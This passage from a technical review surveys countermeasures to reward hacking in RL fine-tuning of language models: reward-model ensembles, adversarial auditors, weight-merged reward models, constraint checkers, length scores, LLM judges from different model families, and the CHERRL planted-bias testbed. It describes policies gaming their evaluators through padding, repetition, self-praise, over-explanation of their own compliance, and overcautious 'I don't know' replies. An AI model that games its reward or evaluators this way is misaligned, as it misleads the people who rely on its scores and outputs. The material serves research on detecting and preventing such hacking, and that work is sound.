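The ensemble removed a little over 60% of the growth in length on all three models. Its answers were still about 50% longer than before PPO, and every method below it in the table produced shorter ones. The effect on quality is unclear. Compared with the single reward model, the ensemble scored 0.1 to 0.8 points lower on ROUGE-L, but GPT-4o rated its answers above the starting model's slightly more often (for example, 58.8% versus 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B). The two measures could easily differ by that much, because GPT-4o penalizes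 rambling and ROUGE-L measures shared wording.

Members with about the same length slope should together lengthen answers as much as any one of them would, so it is surprising that averaging shortened the answers. The summaries of Eisenstein and colleagues came close to the expected result. There are at least two possible explanations for the difference. The single reward model may have had an unusually strong length bias, which the others diluted. Or the members may have agreed about answers of ordinary length but scored very long ones erratically, so that averaging lowered the erratically high scores a policy could otherwise have exploited. Training a policy on each member separately would show which explanation is right.

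Adversarial Reward Auditing adds a different kind of second evaluator. First, a "hacker" policy learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model, while a small classifier, the auditor, learns to tell its answers from good ones by looking at the reward model's internal activations. The ordinary policy then trains on

reward = reward model's score × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

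On the length task γ was 2, so an answer that the auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its score, and one rated 20% likely keeps 4%. This is a softer version of the veto described earlier.

Beigi and colleagues tested the auditor on 500 good answers and 500 exploits from their three tasks, all of which had high scores from the reward model. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits, while the auditor's was 0.89 and 0.21. So the activations contained information about the exploits that the final score had lost, and averaging final scores can't recover it. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers (the second-to-last row of the table) shortened the policy's answers less than using the auditor during training did.

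The comparison with the ensemble isn't entirely even, because the researchers checked the auditor's good examples against a separate measure of quality for each task. This gave the auditor information that an ensemble trained only on preference pairs never receives. They also warn that the auditor may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. If annotators consistently chose padded answers, the auditor's good examples would include them unless the separate check removed them.

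Still, an auditor trained only on sycophancy also reduced length hacking, cutting the average answer from 347 tokens to 178. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy and on cheating in code to the biases its two reward models share from training on the same data.

### What extra evaluators cost

Each extra evaluator must score every answer the policy writes during training. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. If the policy, its frozen starting copy (needed for the KL penalty) and the reward model are all the same size, a GRPO step takes twelve operations per parameter and token: two to write the answer, two to run the frozen copy, two to score the answer and six to update the policy. A second reward model adds two, or 17%. Five reward models bring the total to twenty,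 67% more than with one. The percentage increase in training time is usually smaller, because the policy writes one token at a time while a reward model reads the whole answer at once.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so five need about 70 gigabytes for their parameters alone. Pretraining ensembles also require several pretrained models, which few developers can afford to train for this purpose. Partly for that reason, Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained checkpoints, though these are small by current standards.

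A developer could use the same memory for one larger reward model. In the win rates above, a pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter reward models (3.85 billion in total) did about as well on summaries as a single 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% against 85.3%), and slightly better on the assistant's replies (79.2% against 77.9%). Five fine-tuned copies of the same 770-million-parameter model did worse than the larger model on both tasks. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles and larger reward models each brought gains that the other didn't, so a developer with enough memory may want both.

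Ensemble members can share most of their network to save memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring layers on top of one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores. In a gold-model test, averaged over three seeds, this reached about the same gold score as three complete reward models, and both avoided the decline that a single reward model produced. It also trained faster, with one pass over the preference data instead of three. Ahmed and colleagues say they chose three members because earlier work found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues, whom they cite for this, reported a noticeable gain from the fourth.

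The saving probably comes with less diversity, because each scoring layer is a weighted sum of the same internal features. If one of those features tracks length, and longer answers won more often in the shared data, all three layers will tend to give it a positive weight. Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier work on summaries in which the disagreement between such layers was only weakly related to their errors. They suggest that their own more open-ended data may behave differently.

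Merging goes a step further and leaves only one model to run. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, start from an ordinary reward model and copy parts of each layer into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router sends each token to a few of the others as well. After training on preference data, they average the experts' weights, layer by layer:

merged weights = α × shared expert + Σ (average use of expert i) × expert i

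The average-use figures add up to 1 − α, and α = 0.5 worked best in the tests. The merged model is the same size as the original reward model and takes the same compute to run. For a linear layer, averaging the experts' weights would give the same output as averaging their outputs. Real layers aren't linear, so the merged model only approximates an ensemble.

Fu and Xue compared the merged model with ensembles of four separately trained reward models, using PPO without a KL penalty on a policy of 1.1 billion parameters. The merged model led to higher gold scores than the ensembles did under any of the three combination rules, though its gold score still fell slightly late in training. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 nano, the version that used six experts per token won 22.0% of the time against the averaged ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8%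 against the same ensemble and lost 17.1%. Merging therefore seems to be about as good as averaging four models, with a quarter of the compute for scoring.

The reward models in this experiment were very weak, which limits what the experiment can show about stronger ones. On one helpfulness test, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of pairs, worse than guessing, and the merged model reached 57.6%. Fu and Xue concede that neither ensembles nor weight averaging can prevent reward hacking when the members have the same blind spots, and their own experts start as copies of one model and learn from one dataset.

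Merging also loses the separate scores, so a developer can no longer take the minimum, penalise disagreement, or watch the members' scores diverge during a run, as Coste and colleagues did. The developer also can't remove a member later if it turns out to reward padding. Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture and, in practice, a common starting point, so it can't combine a reward model with a rubric judge or a length rule.

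## Creative writing with a quality model and a second kind of evaluator

Reward models trained on the same preferences often overrate the same long answers. A program or model that only checks whether an answer followed the prompt's instructions may not share that error. In *RLMR*, a study at the Chinese company Tencent, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies for creative writing with a quality reward model alone, with such a constraint checker alone, and with both. This is an unusually direct comparison of one evaluator with two.

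### A penalty set within each group

Liao and colleagues trained the quality model, a Bradley-Terry reward model, on 200,000 human comparisons. The checker is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chat model instructed to list the prompt's requirements and verify each one. An answer passes only if it meets all of them. Liao and colleagues chose this rule because they regard writing that meets only some of its requirements as no better than a complete failure.

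One example in the paper asks for a slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. The quality model gives 8.9 to a 13-word slogan that meets both requirements and 9.0 to a 16-word slogan that starts with the wrong letter. A policy trained on the quality score alone would learn to prefer the second slogan.

A simple remedy is to scale both evaluators' scores from 0 to 1 and average them. Liao and colleagues used this as their fixed-weight baseline. They object that when most answers in a group break a constraint, a well-written answer that also breaks it can still score above the group's average, and GRPO then reinforces it. So they calculate a new penalty for each group, large enough to push every failing answer below the average.

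Suppose a group has n answers whose quality scores add up to S, and k of them fail the check. Subtracting δ from each failing answer lowers the group's mean to (S − kδ)/n. The best failing answer, with a score of r_max, has to end up at least γ below the new mean:

r_max − δ ≤ (S − kδ)/n − γ

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (n · r_max + n · γ − S) / (n − k)

In the paper's example, two answers pass with scores of 8 and 3, one fails with a score of 8, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. This lowers the failing answer's score to 4 and the mean to 5, which puts the failing answer one point below the mean.

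The denominator is n − k because the penalty also lowers the mean that the failing answers must stay below. The more answers fail, the larger the penalty has to be. If they all fail, no penalty works, so the method discards the group and draws another prompt. It also discards groups in which every score is very high or very low.

Here is an invented group in which three of four answers fail. The quality scores are out of 10, and γ is 0.5, the value Liao and colleagues generally used.

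| Answer | Passes the check | Quality score | Advantage, fixed weights | Advantage, dynamic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 9 | +0.58 | −0.06 |
| B | No | 3 | −0.96 | −0.80 |
| C | No | 3 | −0.96 | −0.80 |
| D | Yes | 2 | +1.35 | +1.65 |

With fixed weights, GRPO reinforces A even though it broke the rules. The dynamic method subtracts 21 points from each failing answer, which makes A's advantage slightly negative. The large penalty also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks the guaranteed half-point gap to 0.06. Under both methods, the strongest push goes to D, the worst-written of the four answers.

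### What the second evaluator changed

The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the WritingBench answers out of 10. For WriteEval, Claude Opus 4 compared each answer with the one human experts picked as the best from six strong models, so the win rates are low. ComplexBench and IFEval measure instruction following.

| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
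|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality model only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint checker only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Both, fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Both, dynamic penalty, no discarded groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Both, dynamic penalty | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The quality-only run reached the highest training reward of any run, but its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and its IFEval score fell below the untrained model's. In the run with the dynamic penalty, the quality score rose steadily and the IFEval score did not decline. Liao and colleagues describe the length in that run as controlled.

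The paper calls the quality-only run classic reward hacking. The run's benchmark scores make this less clear, because WritingBench rose by almost a point and the WriteEval win rate doubled. Either the longer answers were better written, or the Claude judges also favoured length. The policy did clearly get worse at following instructions.

Liao and colleagues attribute that decline to the extra length, and one of their examples supports them. When asked for a concise message from a chief executive, the quality-only policy wrote a very long one. But in another example, a doctor asked for a reply to a patient's letter and specified the exact sentence the reply should open with. The policy left that sentence out, an error unrelated to length.

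Even with fixed weights, the checker recovered most of the lost instruction following without lowering the WritingBench score. The dynamic penalty did even better, though part of its lead comes from discarding uninformative groups. Without that step, its lead over fixed weights on WritingBench shrinks from 0.80 points to 0.21. On ComplexBench it keeps about three-quarters of its lead, and on IFEval it does slightly better. The penalty itself therefore seems to have helped mainly with instruction following.

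The dynamic method also beat fixed weights on WritingBench with three other models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. The ComplexBench score was slightly lower with one of them, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

People compared the policies' answers to 200 WriteEval prompts, with ties allowed. They preferred the dynamic policy to the quality-only policy 45.5% of the time, and to the fixed-weight policy 33.5% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. Counting half of the remaining comparisons as wins would be fair only if they were all ties.

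### When a constraint checker limits length

Having two evaluators doesn't by itself explain the shorter answers, because the checker affects length only in groups where longer answers fail more often than shorter ones. If all the answers in a group pass, none is penalized, and the whole reward comes from the quality model, including its length bias. Fixed weights have the same weakness, because adding the same number to every score in a group doesn't change any advantage.

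One WriteEval prompt asks for a short story containing a tank, a toddler and a fishing rod. If a policy writes eight stories that all include these elements and count as short, the checker gives them the same score, so it does not offset any preference the quality model has for the longest one. Another prompt asks for an iPhone advertisement of at least 150 words, so the checker can only push its length upward.

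Explicit length limits probably account for much of the checker's restraint on length. The checker's instructions include a slot for a separate word count, and when that slot is filled, the checker must follow the count instead of its own judgement. The checker must also fail incomplete answers, which discourages a policy from writing until it hits the token limit. Other constraints can restrain length indirectly, since a longer text has more chances to break a formatting rule or use a forbidden word.

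Training on prompts with length limits could also make the policy briefer on other prompts, because the same network answers both. Liao and colleagues don't say how many of their 8,739 training prompts limited length. They also didn't compare answer lengths on prompts with and without a limit, or train a policy with a checker that ignored length. Their results therefore show that a constraint checker can accompany better length control, but not that a second evaluator would improve length control when the prompt sets no limit.

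### A length target for every prompt

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) give every prompt a length requirement, even when the user didn't state one. They wanted a model that could write texts of several thousand words, so they had to prevent answers that were too short as well as too long.

Training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and used three evaluators. A reward model trained on human preferences between pieces of writing scored quality. A length model scored how well the answer fit a word range that another language model, QwQ-32B, had predicted from the prompt. A format model checked that the answer had the required structure and penalised repeated content. GRPO normalised the three scores separately before averaging them.

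An answer inside the predicted range gets a length score of 1. Outside the range, the score is

- length / lower limit, if the answer is too short
- (ceiling − length) / (ceiling − upper limit), if it is too long

For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. If the ceiling is 12,000 words, an essay 300 words below the range scores 0.89, while one 300 words above it scores 0.97. Writing too much lowers the score less than writing too little, at least for essays well below the ceiling.

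The length model also turns some limits into targets. If a user asks for "no more than 2,000 words", the instructions to QwQ-32B set the range at 1,800 to 2,000 words. A 900-word answer stays within the user's limit but gets a length score of 0.5. This suits a developer who wants long texts, but it would be a poor rule for a general assistant.

A policy can exploit a length score by repeating itself to reach the target. The format model penalizes repetition partly to prevent this, but Wu and colleagues found that the policy still sometimes inserted slightly reworded copies of earlier passages to meet the length requirement. It also learned to use stock openings and sophisticated-sounding terms that the quality model scored highly. Stronger checks reduced the most common exploits but did not eliminate them.

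Rewarding the right length did not guarantee that the policy learned to produce it. On WritingBench's separate score for meeting length requirements, the model with all three evaluators but no planning step before the answer scored 7.0. Adding a planning step raised the score to 7.4, and extra pretraining on books and other long texts raised it to 8.5.

The finished model also did well on overall quality. It scored 8.69 on WritingBench, compared with 8.55 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and came first in Arena-Write, a contest between models on 100 writing tasks. The Arena-Write result needs some caution because the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which Wu and colleagues also used to build their quality evaluator. Human annotators also preferred their model to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, although they declared more ties than an automatic judge.

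None of these comparisons isolates the length model's effect. Wu and colleagues tested versions without the planning step and the extra pretraining, but each version used the same three evaluators. LongWriter-Zero therefore shows that a quality model, a length score and a repetition check can work together, but not how long the answers would have become under the quality model alone.

### One judge that compares and explains

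Perhaps the problem is that the usual reward model reduces quality to a single unexplained number, and a second evaluator isn't necessary. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept one evaluator but replaced the usual reward model with a judge that compares two answers. The judge writes principles suited to the prompt, criticises both answers and then scores each from 0 to 10.

Length bias was one concern. Another was a related behavior called over-explanation, in which a policy appends a long explanation of how well its answer meets the user's requirements, sometimes when the answer does not meet them at all. The explanation makes the response longer and may also lead the evaluator to rate the answer higher.

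A constraint checker doesn't necessarily stop a policy from adding self-evaluation to its answers. In the letter example from *RLMR*, the policy trained with the dynamic penalty ends with a note that the letter expresses the doctor's joy and respect and is full of warmth and care. The quality-only policy's letter has no such note. One pair of letters can't establish a pattern, but the Tencent researchers apparently knew of the risk, because they instructed the checker to disregard any self-evaluation in an answer.

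Jia and colleagues at Alibaba built their judge from Qwen3-32B-Base. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only cases in which Claude picked the human-preferred answer in both presentation orders. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred answer higher and −1 for the reverse. The reward for a correct choice was proportionally smaller if the scores were less than two points apart, which taught the judge to separate the answers clearly.

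During training, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares every answer with it. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. Because the reference comes from the policy's latest outputs, the standard rises as the policy improves.

Pairwise comparison alone doesn't remove length bias. If the judge slightly favours longer answers, the longer of two equally good ones still wins, and the binary reward turns that slight preference into a full point. The critique may help by making the judge assess what the extra words contribute, but only if the judge has learned to treat padding as a flaw.

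The training data could also pass on the old bias toward length. Jia and colleagues kept about 10,000 of 30,000 pairs, choosing those in which an ordinary reward model scored the preferred answer high and far above the other. If that reward model favoured length, the selection would tend to keep pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

Jia and colleagues report that their policy kept improving and resisted reward hacking much better than one trained with an ordinary reward model. This is evidence that a single evaluator can do better even without a second one to balance it. However, the ordinary reward model was used with GRPO and the pairwise judge with the random-reference method, so the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the critiques, from comparing answers in pairs or from the change of algorithm.

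### Penalties written during the run

Constraint checkers and length scores need someone to decide in advance what to check. Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, has a second model look for the first evaluator's weaknesses while the policy is training. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above their group's average and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the whole list, and the training reward becomes

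reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose a padded story scores 2.0 and a tighter one scores 1.4. If the padded story triggers one penalty for excessive length and another for a needless epilogue, its reward falls to 1.0, below the tighter story's. A penalty is removed from the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply and writing short stories. MindEval rates the counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates the stories from 0 to 100.

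| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, Dynalize got lower scores from the reward model but higher scores on the benchmark. Its final benchmark scores were also higher than those of the best checkpoints trained on the reward model alone, so stopping those runs early would not have matched it.

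GLM 5.2 also judged both benchmarks, which could favour a policy trained to avoid the flaws GLM 5.2 had identified. For counselling, two other judges, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated the same conversations and gave Dynalize a similar or larger advantage late in training. Baldo and colleagues didn't repeat this check for the stories, so the writing result is less well supported.

The penalties made the counselling replies shorter. When a patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the policy trained only on the reward model replied with about 200 words, including a recap of the patient's week and a list of three suggestions. The Dynalize policy asked what that had looked like, in about 30 words. Many of the 20 counselling penalties target padding, such as three or more sentences restating what the patient said. MindEval's judge also has length guidelines, so some of the improvement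 may have come directly from shorter replies.

In the story run, GLM 5.2 added penalties for excessive length at steps 25, 30 and 45. The first applied to stories well over 2,000 words with extra scenes or epilogues. By step 45 the retirement rule had removed that penalty from the list, and GLM 5.2 wrote a new version for stories of more than 2,500 words. The policy had apparently started writing overlong stories again once the penalty was gone. The retirement rule keeps the list short, but it can also remove a penalty that is still needed.

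GLM 5.2's instructions list length inflation as a typical exploit, along with stacked questions and formulaic openings, so it did not discover length inflation entirely by itself. The method can also find flaws that nobody listed, such as stories that turn a sceptic into a believer within one scene. But it can find an exploit only after it appears in the sampled answers. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread under Dynalize just as they did in the ordinary run, until a penalty covered them explicitly.

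Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with training on the reward model alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the constant updating adds. A fixed list of penalties written before training might have provided much of the same benefit.

They tested whether the discovered flaws could be used to repair the reward model instead. They made about 15,000 new preference pairs, each with a high-scoring counselling reply that triggered no penalties and a rejected reply that triggered at least one. After retraining on these pairs and the original 30,000, the reward model was about as accurate as before (78.6% against 78.5%). On MindEval, a policy trained on it alone still improved at first and then got worse while the reward kept rising. When they ran Dynalize with the retrained model, GLM 5.2 found mostly different exploits. Some still involved padding, but in one the policy ended conversations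 with replies as short as "Night."

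## Judges from different model families as reward and as check

A constraint checker does a different job from a quality model, so the two are likely to make different mistakes. Pairing two language models that mark answers against the same rubric helps only if they don't overrate the same answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that pairing can help. When judges disagreed, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the rating scale, and even groups of two judges were less biased than single judges. But the study used judges only for evaluation. A judge's errors matter far more in training, because the policy keeps producing more of whatever the judge overrates.

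### Two judges from different companies

Controlled tests of training with a pair of judges from different model families are rare. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Judging the Judges*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Each judge read the question, the answer and a rubric, and gave one overall rating. They trained some policies with a single judge and others with one of two pairs: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with DeepSeek-V3.1, or DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini.

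The researchers' own method, RaRE, makes two changes to a plain average of the ratings. It gives more weight to a confident judge, using the probabilities the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5:

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's expected rating is 3 with a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

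RaRE also masks answers on which the judges strongly disagree. In medicine, a gap of more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale triggers the mask. The algorithm then replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the unmasked answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero, so the answer pushes the policy in neither direction. The disagreement penalty described earlier instead pushes the policy away from such an answer.

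The next table gives scores out of 100 on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded every policy. Because it was also a training judge, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade some of the answers.

| Training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | not graded |
| Gemini | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek | 33.8 | 33.2 |
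| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average | 30.7 | not graded |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with mask | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 33.0 | not graded |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weights and mask | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. Masking raised that pair's score, but it then beat DeepSeek alone under only one of the two graders. Only the pair with both changes beat every judge used alone under both graders. It also beat GPT-4o, and its judging fees for the run were $4.46, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o.

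The second grader's scores also provide some evidence about model families. The policies trained on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o lost 3.1 and 5.1 points when GLM graded them, while those trained on other single judges lost 0.7 to 2.0. Some of what the first two policies learned apparently raised scores mainly from OpenAI's models. The policy trained on DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini with both changes lost only 0.9 points, although GPT-4o-mini supplied part of its reward. This is consistent with DeepSeek's ratings having offset much of what only GPT-4o-mini rated highly.

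These results need caution because the confidence intervals in medicine account for the choice of benchmark questions but not for variation between training runs. Some of the other results also look erratic. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4 without a mask, 27.3 when the mask removed about 2% of answers, 33.0 at 5% and 30.1 at 9%. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% should hurt and removing 5% should help. With whole-number ratings instead of confidence weights, the masked pair of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored only 29.5. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only triggered the mask, the score was 34.2, barely above GPT-4o-mini's 33.9.

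In science, the researchers repeated each setting with five seeds. On half of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with known answers, the pair of judges scored 41.2% and the best single judge scored 40.6%. The difference was not significant.

The judges' disagreements seem to have been mostly about strictness. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the mask removed about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than DeepSeek had. In one case, the rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. A strict and a lenient judge from the same family might therefore have worked just as well. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the mask discards cases where one judge correctly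 spots a danger that the other misses.

Answers grew under every single judge for which they report final lengths:

| Training judge | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,610 |
| Gemini | 3,016 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 |
| DeepSeek | 4,260 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 1,815 |

Since the judges from all three companies encouraged longer answers, averaging any two of them should dilute the growth at best. The researchers plot length during training for the pairs but give no final averages. Training with the masked Gemini and DeepSeek pair produced the shortest answers of any pair. Gemini alone lengthened answers least, so its smaller length bias could explain this result without any cancellation between the judges. The experiment therefore can't show that mixing families limits length. The length penalty in the last row kept answers close to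 their original length with only one judge.

The benchmark's length limit also affected the comparison. When the evaluation cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6 on the same questions. It scored 32.2 on the full set of questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Depending on the limit, a developer could conclude that this judge was the worst of the five or better than two of them.

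### What judges from different labs get wrong together

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined which errors judges share. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Most judges were open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that saw no reference answer.

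Errors on individual answers were mostly specific to one judge. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. A second judge would catch many of these. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had memorised wrong answers to specific training questions.

The judges tended to reject correct answers to questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. One strict judge, a Qwen model, rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers of this kind in Llama's training questions. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions of this kind that it had never trained on and whose answers it had known before. When the researchers blocked that reply, Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten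 the answers.

Adding more judges didn't help. When one of four judges from four labs rejected a correct answer on the main question set, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The two models trained on that vote refused to give 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

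A preference for length probably behaves more like the doubt about former capitals, because a policy can apply it to any question. Yue and Vance trained policies with a grader that rewarded long answers, and in all eight runs the policies also wrote longer answers to new questions. The experiment doesn't show whether judges from different labs share this preference, but the six judges in Lin's exam study all tended to score longer answers higher, and all four judges in the length table above made answers longer. A vote among such judges would keep the preference they share, just as it kept the doubt about former capitals.

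These answers were at most 32 tokens long, though, and Yue and Vance leave open whether shared blind spots spread the same way in longer writing. Answers can also become more useful as they get longer. When Llama trained with OLMo as the judge, it began to answer one set of questions in whole sentences. Its answers doubled in length, and it corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes.

### Difference of family or difference of strength

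In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), exploits that worked on a small judge worked less well on a much stronger one from another company. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A second copy of the same model, acting as judge, compared each reply with what the person had said and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

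The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy could reason before replying. In blind comparisons with the real replies, two annotators never preferred the judge-trained models' replies, although they had preferred the untrained model's in 36.5% of cases. The trained models wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in brackets. The judge's completeness score probably encouraged the long replies.

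The researchers blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a reward based on length. The policy then found other exploits, which they don't describe. They report that all the original exploits were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, but they give no figures and didn't train with it because of the cost.

Before training, the two judges had seemed fairly interchangeable. Their scores on 100 samples correlated above 0.5 for both meaning and completeness, so the researchers chose the cheaper one. Comparing two judges on ordinary replies therefore reveals little about how they will differ on the strange replies that training produces.

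The reason Opus overrated the replies less than the Qwen judge did is unclear. Opus comes from a different family, but it is also far more capable, and the Qwen judge may have been biased towards replies from a copy of itself. A simpler explanation is that training selects answers that one particular judge overrates, so almost any other judge will overrate them less. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this even between reward models that differed only in their random seed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by scoring the same replies with a larger Qwen model and with a small model from another company.

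*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) offers some evidence that the judge's strength matters. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, hacking tended to be less severe when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within one model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's own skill from the effect of its advantage over the policy.

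However, a judge's strength does not reliably protect it from exploitation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems with seven judges that compared each answer with a known solution. Policies exploited a 7-billion-parameter general chat model but never the smallest judge, a half-billion-parameter model built to verify answers.

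A judge's model family did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it, either. Two of the seven judges were a model and a version of it fine-tuned for checking mathematics. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning greatly changed which worthless answers the judge accepted.

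Which flaw a policy found first depended on the policy as well as the judge. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as

exposure = how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

The researchers multiply this by the 256 answers in each training step to get the expected number of rewarded exploits. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs. They had taught the policies these patterns beforehand because the original model almost never wrote them.

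The same calculation shows how a second judge could help. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers follow a worthless pattern and one judge accepts 60% of them. That gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. If an answer must also satisfy a second judge, which independently accepts 10%, the figure falls to 0.3. In the main runs, policies never exploited a pattern with a figure below 1.9. But if the second judge accepts everything the first one does, the figure stays at 3.1, even if the judges come from different companies.

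Padding is a harder case than these patterns, which were mostly short and empty. Every policy already produces some answers that are longer than others, so it doesn't have to discover longer answers before they can be rewarded. A second judge can therefore reduce exposure only if it does not reward the extra text.

### A second judge that plants the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also use two judges, but for the opposite purpose. In their test environment, CHERRL, the second judge deliberately makes the reward worse so that researchers can watch a policy exploit a known flaw. The *Dual-Judge* formula is

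training reward = clean score + 0.5 × planted bonus

An ordinary rubric judge gives the clean score. The second judge checks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise in the answer, and returns 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.5 and self-praise gets 1.0, which beats a better answer with a clean score of 0.9 and no self-praise. The researchers record both parts separately, so they can see when the bonus rises while the clean score stalls or falls.

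Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time, in training on instruction following and on health questions. The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight settings. The benchmark in the table is IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health.

| Training task | Planted preference | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
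|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A set output format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessings | No hacking seen | – |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
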